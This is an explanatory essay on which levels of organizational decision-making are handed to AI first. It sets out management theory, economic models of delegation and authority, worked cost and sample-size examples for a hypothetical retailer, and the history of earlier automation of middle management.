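# Which levels of organizational decision-making are handed to AI first

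## Levels of decision and degrees of handover

Organizations make decisions of very different sizes. A clerk approves a refund, a manager sets next month's rota, and a board votes to buy a competitor. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now take part in all of these, either by giving advice or by acting on their own. The question of which decisions pass to AI first therefore involves both how high in the organization a decision sits and how much of it people hand over. A chief executive who asks a chatbot about a merger is using AI in a major decision but keeps the power to decide, whereas a support desk that lets software pay refunds on its own has handed over a small decision.

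### Three levels, and a line that cuts across them

The usual names for the levels go back to Robert Anthony of Harvard Business School, who in 1965 sorted managerial activity into three kinds. Strategic planning is deciding on the organization's objectives and the resources and policies for reaching them. Management control is making sure that managers use those resources well to meet the objectives. Operational control is making sure that specific tasks get done. The matching decisions are strategic (rare, costly, hard-to-reverse choices about goals or direction), managerial (how to use people, budgets and processes to meet goals already set) and operational (frequent choices about a single case or transaction).

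In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Morton (1971) used Anthony's scheme to examine what information each level of decision needs. Operational decisions constantly need detailed, accurate data, mostly from inside the organization. Strategic decisions draw on broad, aggregated information, much of it from outside, that people seldom consult and that can be fairly rough. Managerial decisions fall in between, and managers get much of their information by talking to people. Gorry and Morton point out that strategic planning is so irregular that it is hard to tell whether anyone did it well. This matters for AI because a firm can compare ten thousand automated refunds with what its clerks would have paid, but it may enter only four new countries in a decade and never sees what would have happened had it stayed out.

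Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, classified decisions differently in 1960. A decision is *programmed* to the extent that it is repetitive and someone has worked out a definite procedure for it, and *nonprogrammed* to the extent that it is new, ill-structured, or so important that it "deserves a custom-tailored treatment". The two types are ends of a continuum. Gorry and Morton prefer the words "structured" and "unstructured", which depend less on the computer and more on the nature of the problem.

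Anthony sorts decisions by their purpose and Simon by how people go about them, so operational decisions are not always routine and strategic ones are not always novel. Suppose a shift supervisor has to decide whether to shut down a plant over a vibration nobody has heard before. The decision is operational, because it concerns one machine on one shift, but no procedure covers it. Gorry and Morton give the example of job-shop scheduling, the choice of which jobs to run on which machines, for which no good automatic method existed in 1971. They also class the location of a factory, and an oil company's mix of large tankers, small tankers and pipelines, as strategic decisions that cost models can largely settle.

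The line between structured and unstructured decisions also moves. Reordering stock was once the job of a well-paid middle manager, whose skill could make a big difference to profits. By 1971 a formula did better on standard items, on average, than most people. The decision had always been operational, but it became structured once somebody understood it well enough to write it down. So "AI takes the operational decisions first" and "AI takes the routine decisions first" are separate predictions. They agree about refunds but differ on the plant shutdown and the factory site, so evidence from refunds cannot show which is right.

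### The stages of a decision

AI can also take over only part of a decision. Simon divided decision-making into three phases: looking for conditions that call for a decision, inventing and analysing possible actions, and choosing one. Gorry and Morton call a decision fully structured only when rules cover all three. The simple stock case qualifies because an order goes out whenever stock falls below a set point, and a formula gives the quantity. When rules can't cover one phase, people handle it and the machine does the rest.

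Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, include what happens after a choice is made. They divide the decision process into four steps: initiation (producing proposals), ratification (choosing which to carry out), implementation, and monitoring of the results. They argue that large organizations separate the people who propose and implement decisions from those who ratify and monitor them, because the managers who make proposals do not bear most of the financial consequences.

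Together, the two accounts give about six stages: framing the decision (setting the problem, the kinds of option that count and the criteria), gathering and analysing the options, recommending one, choosing, executing the choice, and reviewing how it went. Human-factors research has long treated the stages as separable. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) recounts how Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split automation into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, each of which can be automated to a different degree.

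This makes the phrase "the AI decided" ambiguous. A system might frame the question, gather the options, recommend one, carry out the chosen option and report on the results, while a person only chooses. The person formally makes the decision, but the separation that Fama and Jensen describe has mostly gone, because the same system makes the proposals and supplies the evidence on whether past proposals worked.

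### From advice to full delegation

Engineers have graded the handover of control for decades. According to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), the practice began with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, includes a similar scale. At the lowest level, the system offers no help. As the levels rise, it lists all the alternatives, narrows them to a few, suggests one, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person vetoes in time, and then acts and reports afterwards. At the highest level, it acts with no human intervention.

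For organizations, four degrees will do:

- *Advice*: a person may accept or reject the output before anything happens.
- *A default with a veto*: the system announces what it will do, and does it unless someone objects in time.
- *Delegation within limits*: the system decides and acts without case-by-case approval, up to some bound on amount or type, and passes everything else to a person.
- *Full delegation*: no such bound applies to that class of decision, though people may still read the records or switch the system off.

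The biggest step is from advice to veto, because the AI's decision then goes ahead if a busy manager does nothing, whereas under advice it would not. Strictly speaking, a veto default is already a form of delegation, since nobody has to approve anything. How much control the manager keeps depends on the number of decisions and the time she has to review each one. She can read one staffing plan if she has a day to object, but not several hundred refunds with thirty seconds for each.

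The FAA ladder measures how independently a system acts in a given case, while limits define which cases it may act on. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, calls the range of permitted decisions "authority" and the independence of their execution "autonomy". The distinction is useful for AI agents, systems that plan and take a series of actions with software tools and limited human involvement. A refund agent might handle refunds of up to $100 without supervision but have no authority over larger ones.

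Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask permission before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a narrow task. If so, a benchmark score is poor evidence of handover, because what an organization could delegate may be far from what it has delegated.

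Feng and colleagues also notice a problem with ladders in general. An agent that needs only a simple approval to go ahead poses risks similar to those of an agent that needs none. They list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems for agents whose users act as approvers.

### One retailer, three decisions

At an imaginary retailer with two hundred shops, a customer wants a refund for a $60 kettle, a regional manager needs next month's staffing plan, and the board is considering expanding into Portugal.

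| Degree of handover | Refund (operational) | Staffing plan (managerial) | Entry into Portugal (strategic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The system suggests paying; a clerk accepts or refuses. | The system drafts a plan; the manager edits and publishes it. | The system recommends Portugal; the board debates and votes. |
| Default with a veto | The system pays in ten minutes unless the clerk stops it. | The plan takes effect on Friday unless the manager objects. | The system signs the first leases on 1 March unless the board votes no. |
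| Delegation within limits | The system settles claims up to $100 and passes on the rest. | The system sets hours within a fixed budget; the manager handles hiring and dismissals. | The system may spend $2 million on a trial; the board decides on anything larger. |
| Full delegation | The system settles every claim. | The system sets staffing and staff budgets in every shop. | The system picks countries, commits capital and withdraws; the board reads about it afterwards. |

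The refund column describes fairly ordinary software, but the bottom of the Portugal column is hard to picture in any real company. Part of the reason is that the Portugal decision is harder to reverse. The wrong leases bind the firm for years, while a wrong refund costs sixty dollars and the next one can be right.

Limits also work less well further to the right. A cap on refunds roughly limits the damage, but a staffing system can stay within its budget and still badly disrupt the month by giving every experienced worker the same weekend off. With Portugal, the limit changes the decision itself, because once the trial has staff and customers, the board can no longer choose freely about the larger step.

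The three decisions also affect each other. Setting the $100 limit was a managerial decision. If the system proposes raising it to $200 and the manager agrees, the same software is a delegate at one level and an adviser at the next. A system that sets every price in every shop would help determine whether the retailer is a discount chain, regardless of the board's written strategy.

### Formal and real authority

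The table records who has permission to decide, but someone else may control the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over what is decided *real authority*. Shareholders have limited control over the board, which top executives may dominate, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. The usual reason is that the boss knows much less than her subordinate, so she often does best to accept the proposal.

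The gap between formal authority and how decisions are actually made is older than AI, and it complicates any attempt to hand decisions over. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) gives the example of an invented consumer-goods firm where the person everyone relies on to approve discounts has no formal authority to do so. An AI agent that followed the firm's documented roles would comply with policy but would not reflect how the firm actually decides.

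Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that AI can also acquire real authority informally, by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even while managers keep the final sign-off. Suppose the retailer's system began with forty countries and showed the board three, ranked by how soon the investment would pay for itself. The board would choose among those three, but the other thirty-seven countries and every criterion except speed of payback would have been excluded without a vote.

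Some of that control may belong to the company that sells the system. Park gave several language models scenarios with two options and compared Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, in which a vendor trains a model to follow values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. Leading commercial models were at least about as rigid, though the evidence for them is indirect because outsiders cannot test the versions that existed before alignment training. The experiment used constructed scenarios and no real managers. It is evidence that the range of recommendations an AI adviser gives can be narrow, but it did not measure how often people follow them.

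An organization chart doesn't show whether a human approver still has real authority. Zheng and colleagues' work on scientific teams suggests judging this by whether she can inspect the evidence, request further checks and overrule the recommendation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that she needs the time and competence to do so. Even then, automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) can reduce her approval to a formality.

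### Two paths, and what counts as "first"

There are two main hypotheses about which level comes first. On the *bottom-up path*, delegation starts with operational decisions, which are frequent, easy to check and do little harm when wrong, and then moves up the hierarchy as confidence grows. On the *advice-first path*, AI first gains influence at the top by advising leaders, who come to defer to it.

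Theory gives the advice-first path mixed support. *AI as Strategist* concludes that AI needs less formal authority where its analysis is strongest, so it could influence a boardroom without any right to decide. This assumes that AI excels where data are rich and struggles for credibility where judgment dominates, and much of strategy is judgment. An article from the Rotman School of Management on Van den Steen's model of strategy points to another obstacle, which is that strategies from a firm's leader generally work better than those from outsiders or consultants. The leader controls the key decisions, and others believe the leader's commitment will hold. An AI adviser is in the consultant's position, which gives a chief executive more reason to present the strategy as her own than to ignore the AI's advice.

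The two paths can also start at the same time. The FAA standard recommends that automation do no more than suggest a preferred option for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, and it allows high levels of automation where both are low. A retailer that followed this rule would delegate refunds to AI but only take its advice on Portugal. The hypotheses differ on whether delegation then spreads to higher-level decisions or top managers come to defer to the AI's advice.

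Which level came first depends on whether one counts advice, delegation or real authority. Advice can reach every level at once, and perhaps reaches the top earliest, since an executive can ask a chatbot a question before anyone connects it to the payment system. Delegation requires that connection, along with permissions and limits, so it probably begins with operational decisions. It also leaves records that a researcher can find. Real authority is much harder to date and need not follow delegation. An agent that refunds any purchase returned within thirty days has full power to act but decides almost nothing, because whoever wrote the thirty-day rule already made the decision. Conversely, a board that always adopts the country an AI recommends may have handed over much of its real authority without delegating anything.

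Job losses among junior employees don't necessarily mean that AI is taking over decisions from the bottom up. IMD, a Swiss business school, reports a 13% relative decline in employment for early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson describes a workforce pyramid that is losing its broad base. But many junior employees decide very little; they prepare the comparisons and drafts from which their seniors choose. Where AI replaces them, it may gain influence over decisions made near the top.

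## Economic models of what a firm delegates

Economists assume that an owner or manager hands over a decision when she expects to gain by it, and then work out which decisions those are. Each of the main models isolates a factor that affects which decisions are handed over first, such as who knows more or how often hard cases come up. None was designed to rank operational, managerial and strategic decisions, and the two oldest long predate today's AI.

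### A boss who knows less than her subordinate

Aghion and Tirole model a boss and a subordinate who can carry out one project or none. At first all the projects look alike, and some are bad enough that neither person would choose one at random. The boss's favourite project is worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth b to him and, on average, αB to her, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely their interests align. Each can try to learn what the projects are worth. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and a higher chance of success takes more effort.

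If the boss holds formal authority and knows the payoffs, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate knows them, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it. Her expected payoff is therefore

EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her effort.

The subordinate has real authority when he is informed and his superior is not. If she becomes informed with probability E and he does with probability e, this happens with probability (1 − E)e. She investigates until the marginal disutility of effort equals its marginal benefit, (1 − αe)B, where B is her gain from her preferred project and α measures how closely his interests match hers. She therefore investigates less when he is more likely to be informed or when their interests are closer.

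As an invented example, suppose that α is 0.9 and that the boss, given how burdensome effort is for her, chooses E = 0.8(1 − αe). With a human analyst who successfully investigates half his cases, she is informed 44% of the time, and his proposal settles 28% of decisions. If he is replaced by an AI system that successfully investigates 95% of cases, she is informed only 12% of the time and its proposal settles 84% of decisions, even though the organization chart has not changed. Other numbers would give different percentages, but the direction of these changes is the same whenever each extra unit of effort is harder than the last.

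Aghion and Tirole give two reasons for handing over the formal right to decide as well. A subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more to gain from investigating, so he investigates harder. And giving him a decision that matters a lot to him and little to the boss compensates him at little loss to her. Since delegating means she loses control, they expect firms to delegate decisions that are minor for the boss, or where she trusts the subordinate, and to keep those she knows well from experience. They think this fits what firms do, since divisions often decide on manufacturing, purchasing and short-term investment, while head office has traditionally kept long-term investment, advertising and bargaining with unions.

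Both reasons apply to people but not to an AI system, which analyses a case just as thoroughly when somebody may overrule it and takes no pay cut in return for the last word. The model therefore gives a firm little reason to grant AI formal authority at any level, but AI can still gain real authority wherever the boss is badly informed. This favours the advice-first path. Aghion and Tirole also show that a boss is more likely to approve a recommendation without checking it when she has too many subordinates to follow, or when a decision is urgent and each day of investigation reduces profit, as when a board has ten days to answer a takeover bid.

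At the other end of the firm, though, the model leaves out the cost of approval itself. In the model, approving a recommendation without reading it costs nothing. But approving 200,000 refunds a year is expensive even if nobody reads them, and a firm can save that money only by giving up the approval. The model also assumes that the boss knows α. If she overestimates how well an AI system's recommendations serve her interests, she will check too little and so may not discover her mistake.

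### Withholding authority to keep people working

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model a principal who can let either a human agent or an AI decide. The AI's choices serve the principal's interests better, but she may also need the human to work at learning what the options are worth, and the human will do so only if the expected benefit justifies the effort. When the principal wants that effort, she is more likely to let the human decide. She also invests less in making the AI reliable and may adopt a biased AI.

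A firm can benefit from spending less on an AI system's reliability, as an invented example shows. A shop manager has to choose between two layouts for the Christmas season. The AI picks the better one 80% of the time. If the manager spends a week talking to customers, she picks it 90% of the time, but she thinks the week is worthwhile only if it raises her accuracy by at least 15 percentage points. The week would add only 10 points, so she skips it and follows the AI, and the firm gets the better layout 80% of the time. If the AI were right only 70% of the time, the week would add 20 points, so she would do the work and the firm would get the better layout 90% of the time. A biased AI could also lead her to do the work, because she would be less willing to accept its choice. If the AI had the final say, she would gain nothing from the week.

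In an article for Stanford's business school, Miller (2020) describes the same danger in everyday settings such as driving, where giving AI too much authority can unintentionally reduce human motivation. Miller adds that AI systems often cope less well than people do in unusual circumstances, when a firm most needs someone who has been paying attention.

This argument is strongest when someone has to find out things that no database holds. A clerk applying a thirty-day refund rule has little to discover, but a regional manager can learn which supervisors refuse to work together, and a board can learn whether a target company's founders mean to stay. Under the model, firms therefore have a reason to keep managerial and strategic decisions in human hands for longer, even when AI would choose better than a person who has not gathered this information. That reason weakens as AI improves, and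 once the AI picks the right layout 92% of the time, the manager's week of work adds nothing.

Researchers have tested little of this. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on AI and workplace design and found that only 14 bore directly on who gets to decide.

### Sending the hard cases upward

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano proposed a different reason for hierarchy: knowledge is expensive to acquire and most problems are easy. Production workers learn to handle the common problems and pass the rest to specialists, so the firm does not have to teach everyone everything. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job that way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that early empirical work has confirmed many of the theory's main implications, though that work studied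 firms made up of people.

Suppose a worker can solve a share z of the problems she meets, and each one she passes to a specialist takes a fraction t of the specialist's time. One specialist can then support 1/(t(1 − z)) workers. If t is a tenth, the specialist can support 25 workers who each solve 60% of their problems, or 50 who each solve 80%.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to this hierarchy. In the model, firms have at most two layers, workers who do routine production and solvers who help them. Any firm can rent AI agents, all with the same knowledge, and computing power is plentiful compared with human time. An autonomous AI can fill either role, while a non-autonomous one can only give advice.

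If an autonomous AI has about as much knowledge as a typical worker had before it arrived, firms always use it in the bottom layer. Cheap workers make solvers more valuable, so the most able human workers move up into solving. If the AI has as much knowledge as a solver had, firms always use it as a solver (and perhaps as a worker too), and the least able human solvers move down into routine work. An AI that keeps improving would therefore be used first as a worker and later as a solver. Ide and Talamàs point out that its role also depends on the workforce, since the same AI could count as a worker in a rich economy and as a solver in a poorer one.

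A non-autonomous AI works only as a solver, and only the least knowledgeable workers use it. Total output is lower than with an autonomous AI because some of the computing power goes unused, and the gains are distributed differently. In the setting that Ide and Talamàs use for their charts, knowledge is spread evenly, each request for help takes half of a solver's time, and an advanced AI can solve 85% of problems. Their formulas imply that the least knowledgeable person earns about 0.36 units of output before AI, 0.43 with autonomous AI and 0.85 with non-autonomous AI. The most knowledgeable person earns about 1.58 before AI and 2.00 with autonomous AI. If the people who choose a firm's AI are mostly the knowledgeable ones, they have a personal reason to prefer the autonomous kind.

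As evidence of such reshuffling, Ide and Talamàs cite what they call anecdotal cases of junior lawyers who moved on to client work once AI took over document review, and of junior bankers who now have less contact with senior partners.

The model fits poorly with the advice-first path. In the model, an executive who knows more than the AI gains nothing by asking it, so advice goes to the bottom of the firm. But the model puts all knowledge on a single scale, and real knowledge varies by subject. The retailer's chief executive surely knows more than any AI about her own shops and less about Portuguese employment law, so she could benefit from advice even if she is the better decision-maker overall. The model's solvers also handle the hard cases passed up to them, such as the plant vibration nobody has heard before, but do not choose which business the firm is in, as a strategist would. The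 theory therefore bears more directly on the distinction between routine and unfamiliar decisions than on the one between operational and strategic decisions.

### The price of a layer of management

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) base their model in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* on costs alone. They have not tested the July 2026 model on real firms. For each task, the firm adds a person's pay to a charge for human risks such as mistakes and absence. It compares this total with the sum of the AI's running cost, a share of its set-up cost, and a charge for reliability, legal and reputational risks. The firm then gives the whole task to whichever is cheaper, unless a rule requires a person to do part of it.

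Human managers cost more at each higher level. In a firm with three layers of management, where each level costs 30% more than the one below, the lowest manager costs 1.3 times as much as a line worker and the chief executive costs 2.2 times as much. Banerjee and colleagues assume that the cost of AI rises no faster across levels than the cost of human managers. The firm might therefore save the most by replacing the chief executive, if only pay is considered.

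Middle managers are the most exposed only under a further condition. Replacing someone must become less feasible as one moves up the hierarchy, and savings must grow faster than feasibility shrinks up to some level, then more slowly above it. As a rough illustration, suppose that replacing a line worker, a middle manager and an executive would save $20,000, $50,000 and $200,000 a year, and that it is feasible in 90%, 60% and 10% of cases. Multiplying savings by feasibility gives expected savings of $18,000, $30,000 and $20,000, so the middle manager is most at risk. If replacement were feasible for 20% of executives, the expected saving there would be $40,000, and executives would be most at risk instead. These figures are invented, and nobody has good real ones, so the model is weak grounds for forecasting the end of middle management.

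Banerjee and colleagues warn against reading their model as a theory of how authority moves. A firm can dismiss half its middle managers and still leave their decisions to humans by passing them to the managers who remain. Under some conditions the model does produce a flatter firm, in which each manager has more subordinates on average. In Aghion and Tirole's account, managers stretched in this way check less and approve more. Cutting a layer of managers could therefore shift real authority to AI at higher levels of the firm, although neither model contains the whole sequence.

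### Refunds, staffing plans and acquisitions

A single inequality captures much of the trade-off. Delegating a class of decisions to AI pays if

h − c − F/n > Δe · L.

The left side is the saving per decision, which is what a person costs (h), minus what the AI costs to run (c), minus the yearly set-up and maintenance cost (F) divided by the number of decisions a year (n). The right side is the extra damage, which is the AI's error rate minus the human error rate (Δe), multiplied by the average loss from an error (L). The following figures for the retailer with two hundred shops are invented, and F is $200,000 in every case.

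| | Refunds | Monthly staffing plans | Acquisitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year (n) | 200,000 | 2,400 | 2 |
| Human cost (h) | $4 | $150 | $400,000 |
| AI running cost (c) | $0.10 | $1 | $1,000 |
| Set-up cost per decision (F/n) | $1 | $83 | $100,000 |
| Saving per decision | $2.90 | $66 | $299,000 |
| Extra error rate (Δe) | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |
| Loss per error (L) | $50 | $2,000 | $100 million |
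| Extra losses per decision | $0.50 | $60 | $5 million |
| Net result of delegating | +$2.40 | about +$6 | about −$4.7 million |

Delegating refunds gains the firm $480,000 a year. That gain would disappear only if the AI's error rate were at least 5.8 percentage points higher than the clerks'. A firm with fewer than about 59,000 refunds a year would lose money on the same system.

Pay has little effect on whether a firm should delegate acquisitions. Even a free AI would save only $400,000 per deal, against $5 million in extra losses. At the stated costs, delegation would save money only if the AI's error rate were within 0.3 percentage points of the human rate. Delegating staffing plans is close to break-even. If the AI's error rate is 3.5 points above the human rate instead of 3, the gain of $6 becomes a loss of about $4.

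The order reverses when AI advises instead of deciding. Suppose that AI advice on acquisitions cuts the board's error rate by one percentage point. That saves an average of $1 million per deal, so after $101,000 in AI costs the firm is about $0.9 million better off, even though it still pays for all the human work. Advice on refunds would add $1.10 to the clerk's $4 for each refund, so it would have to cut the error rate by 2.2 percentage points to pay for itself. If the clerks get only 2% of refunds wrong, even perfect advice would cost more than it saves. On these figures, a sensible firm would take AI advice on decisions at the top while delegating those at the bottom.

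The inequality overstates the benefit of delegation because it treats errors as independent. A single AI system makes every refund decision, so a customer who finds a trick that works once can repeat it or sell it. Ten thousand false refunds of $50 would cost $500,000 and wipe out the year's gain.

### Too few decisions to learn from

Everything above assumes that AI makes more mistakes than people. Suppose instead that its error rate on acquisitions is five percentage points lower than theirs. Delegation then avoids $5 million in losses and saves $299,000 in costs per deal, for a gain of about $5.3 million per deal, or $10.6 million a year. That is more than twenty times the gain from delegating refunds, so on paper the firm should delegate its top-level decisions first.

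The trouble is finding out whether the AI really is better. Say the board gets 40% of its acquisitions wrong and the AI would get 35% wrong. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of decisions needed in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470.

Distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 3% one on refunds takes about 3,800 decisions in each group, which the retailer reaches in two weeks. Distinguishing error rates of 20% and 23% on staffing plans would take about two and a half years. A board that makes two acquisitions a year and lets AI decide one of them would need 1,470 years to compare AI's error rate with its own. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that someone can tell fairly soon whether a deal was a mistake. The answer may take five years, and the board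 never learns whether it was right to turn a deal down.

A larger gap would be easier to detect. If the AI got only 20% of acquisitions wrong, about 80 decisions per group would be enough, but collecting them would still take 80 years. The firm could pool its deals with those of other companies, but it would then be comparing a retailer's purchases with a drug maker's. It could have the AI judge past deals, but the AI's training text may include press reports of how they turned out. The best substitute is probably to test the AI on smaller questions that a deal depends on and that can soon be checked, such as next year's sales or how many of the target's customers will leave. A good record on these questions is real evidence, but it does not show that the AI can weigh the answers against each other, which is much of what the board does.

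A more basic objection is that a board need not wait for statistical significance. If it thinks AI is more likely to be better than worse, by enough to matter, it should delegate now, just as it would hire a chief executive on the evidence of far fewer than 1,470 past decisions. This is correct as decision theory, but the choice then depends on the board's prior beliefs, which its experience will hardly correct.

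*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) models a firm that acts on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and that of a separately validated process, and adjusts the AI's weight as evidence comes in. The weight depends mainly on validated results, not on the AI's reported confidence. In simulations, this policy did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good, while a simpler rule that falls back quickly on the validated process did best when the AI was persistently poor. Dixon also replayed the policy on historical market data. The policy suits markets because prices provide results every day and a fund can give a recommendation 30% weight. It would also suit refunds. For a firm that makes two acquisitions a year, the AI's weight in those decisions would stay close to the board's initial setting.

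Scarce feedback affects advice too. To confirm that advice had cut the board's error rate from 40% to 39%, the firm would need about 37,500 decisions in each group, so the $0.9 million gain is no easier to verify than the gain from delegation. But advice costs less to try, since a board can start taking it for about $100,000 per deal and keep the right to ignore it. Scarce feedback therefore holds back formal delegation at the top much more than it holds back AI's influence through advice. If the board follows bad advice, the losses are as large as under delegation, and the board will not be able to see them in its record for years.

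### Politics, status and liability

All these models assume that whoever makes the choice weighs costs and benefits for the firm. In practice, people usually decide whether to automate work below their own. A vice-president who could save $400,000 by automating either her department's decisions or her own will tend to notice the savings in her department first. AI would then spread from the bottom up even where the inequality favoured starting at the top. Managers may also bring in AI as an adviser for political reasons, such as wanting a recommendation that appears neutral in a budget fight. Aghion and Tirole come closest to covering this, because their subordinate has private interests and they discuss firms with several quarrelling bosses. But their boss cares only about profit and gives up control as soon as doing so raises it.

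Status works against delegating large decisions. Making them is much of the appeal of a senior job, so a board might keep deciding on acquisitions itself even if it believed the $5.3 million figure. Competition can push firms to delegate if those that still check everything start to lose business to faster rivals that don't.

Liability appears in the models only as a cost. L measures the loss from a mistake but not who is responsible for it, and Banerjee and colleagues take legal risk as a given number. Who is responsible matters a great deal to the director who signs. If the law holds her responsible for a failed merger, she has reason to keep the formal decision, and perhaps also to have an AI's recommendation on file when she makes it.

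## What earlier waves of automation took over

People have forecast that machines would run companies for almost as long as businesses have used computers, so roughly sixty years of experience bear on the two paths. By 2020, organizations had delegated enormous numbers of operational decisions to machines. They had also bought a good deal of computing for their executives, but had gained much less from it.

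### Two early forecasts

In a 1958 *Harvard Business Review* article, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted that by the 1980s computers would take over most of the routine decisions and communication that occupied middle managers. Firms would need far fewer middle managers, and most of those who stayed would do more programmed work. Top managers would no longer depend on layers of subordinates for information, so they would take back control they had delegated and do even more of the planning and innovating. This forecast fits neither the bottom-up nor the advice-first path, because computers take over decisions in the middle and people at the top gain authority.

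Herbert Simon went further in a 1957 speech written with his colleague Allen Newell, announcing that the world now had machines "that think, that learn, and that create" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation, he predicted that in much less than twenty-five years they would be technically able to perform every human function in an organization, including making nonprogrammed decisions.

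Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, highlights Simon's argument from comparative advantage that an organization gives machines the work where their lead over people is largest, even if machines are better at everything. If computers made investment decisions a hundred times faster than executives but handled employee grievances only ten times faster, at equal quality, computers would do the investing and executives would hear the grievances. In most firms, large investments are decided near the top and grievances much lower down, so Simon's order of handover has little to do with hierarchy.

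Simon expected machines to match the brain at solving problems within about ten years, which was decades too early. Langlois still thinks Simon's essay predicted well how people and machines would divide the work. Machines took over predictable tasks, including complicated calculations, and people moved towards less predictable work, such as maintenance, design and management. Firms also made conditions more predictable to suit the machines, much as railway companies laid track because a locomotive cannot cross rough ground.

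Eight years after making his forecast, Leavitt checked it with Klahr in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*. They found that computers had changed many routine jobs at lower levels but had hardly touched top managers' jobs. Middle managers "have not been swept away", they wrote. Firms seemed to be centralizing information, but it was less apparent that they were centralizing decisions. Leavitt added, a little defensively by his own account, that 1966 was not yet 1986.

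Klahr and Leavitt also offered a reason for the pattern. New problems often enter an organization at the top, in vague form. Executives work out what the problem is and, if it will recur, pass it down through levels that each define it more tightly. By the time it reaches the bottom, it has explicit steps, as a payroll does, and a program can follow them about as well as a department can. A decision to expand a factory never reaches that stage. On this account, computers take over operational decisions first because people higher up have already structured them, which would also explain why computers don't simply go on to take over higher-level decisions.

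### Middle managers and who controlled the computers

Over the next thirty years, researchers got conflicting results when they studied whether computers reduced the number of middle managers. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993) reviewed sixteen studies. Seven suggested that information technology reduces the number of middle managers, including a study of nineteen insurance companies in which computers removed whole levels of management. Nine suggested the opposite. At a shoe manufacturer that computerized merchandising and production planning, clerical staff fell by 17% and managerial staff rose by more than 22%.

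One of the nine studies, of 53 state employment agencies in the United States, described a "cascade". Automation freed the lowest managers from routine work. Their superiors noticed the spare time and handed down some of their own responsibilities, which freed the superiors to take on work from the level above. Automation began at the bottom, as the bottom-up path predicts, but human authority then moved down the hierarchy.

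Pinsonneault and Kraemer thought two factors could reconcile the studies: who controlled decisions about computing, and whether the organization centralized its other decisions. Top managers who control computing use it to replace middle managers, because they want lower costs and dislike depending on subordinates who can withhold information. Middle managers who control computing use it to expand their units, because larger units bring them more pay and status. Centralization matters because middle managers in centralized organizations mostly relay information and apply rules, and that work is easier to automate.

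| | Top managers control computing | Middle managers control computing |
|---|---|---|
| Other decisions centralized, middle jobs routine | Large fall in middle managers | Small rise |
| Other decisions decentralized, middle jobs need judgment | Small fall | Large rise |

Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1997), in *Middle Management Downsizing*, surveyed 155 city governments. IT was associated with fewer middle managers where decision authority was centralized and with more where it was decentralized. The effect depended above all on who controlled computing decisions and whose interests those decisions served. Much the same technology had opposite effects in different cities, which makes it hard to forecast such effects from technical capability alone.

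The survey shows only an association, and cities that already wanted fewer managers may have centralized computing to reduce their number. City governments also have no competitors that might force them to change. The most important limit is that the survey counted managers, not the decisions that cities handed to machines.

*Exploring the Role of Information Technology in Organizational Downsizing* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 2002) helps separate cause from effect by following two Californian cities from 1985 to 1995, drawing on 73 interviews. Both cities made small staff cuts while money was adequate and large ones after 1990, when recession hit and state and federal funding fell. IT made the cuts easier but did not cause them. The city with better systems moved people out of middle management into operational and customer-facing jobs and kept its services going, while the other cut across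 the board. Both cities centralized authority over computing, so the comparison cannot show whether a city whose middle managers controlled computing would have behaved differently.

One good case supports Leavitt and Whisler. Pinsonneault and Kraemer describe research by Harland Prechel on a large steel manufacturer that automated its accounting and budgeting. Control moved to top management, middle managers lost many of their decisions, and four layers of management disappeared.

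### What organizations actually delegated

Consumer lending was among the earliest areas where companies handed over judgment on a large scale. Fair, Isaac and Company sold its first credit-scoring system in 1958, the year of Leavitt and Whisler's article. Scoring spread through finance companies and credit cards, the general-purpose FICO score arrived in 1989, and in 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American mortgages, introduced automated underwriting. A statistical model estimates each applicant's chance of default, d. If a good loan earns G and a bad one loses L, lending pays when

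(1 − d)G > dL, or d < G/(G + L).

If, to use invented figures, a lender gains $300 (G) on a repaid loan and loses $2,700 (L) on a default, it should accept anyone whose risk of default is below 10%. Typically, the software accepts clear cases, rejects hopeless ones and sends a band in between to a human underwriter. Credit-policy staff choose the cut-off and the width of the band, and the loan officer who once assessed applicants in person handles the remaining cases.

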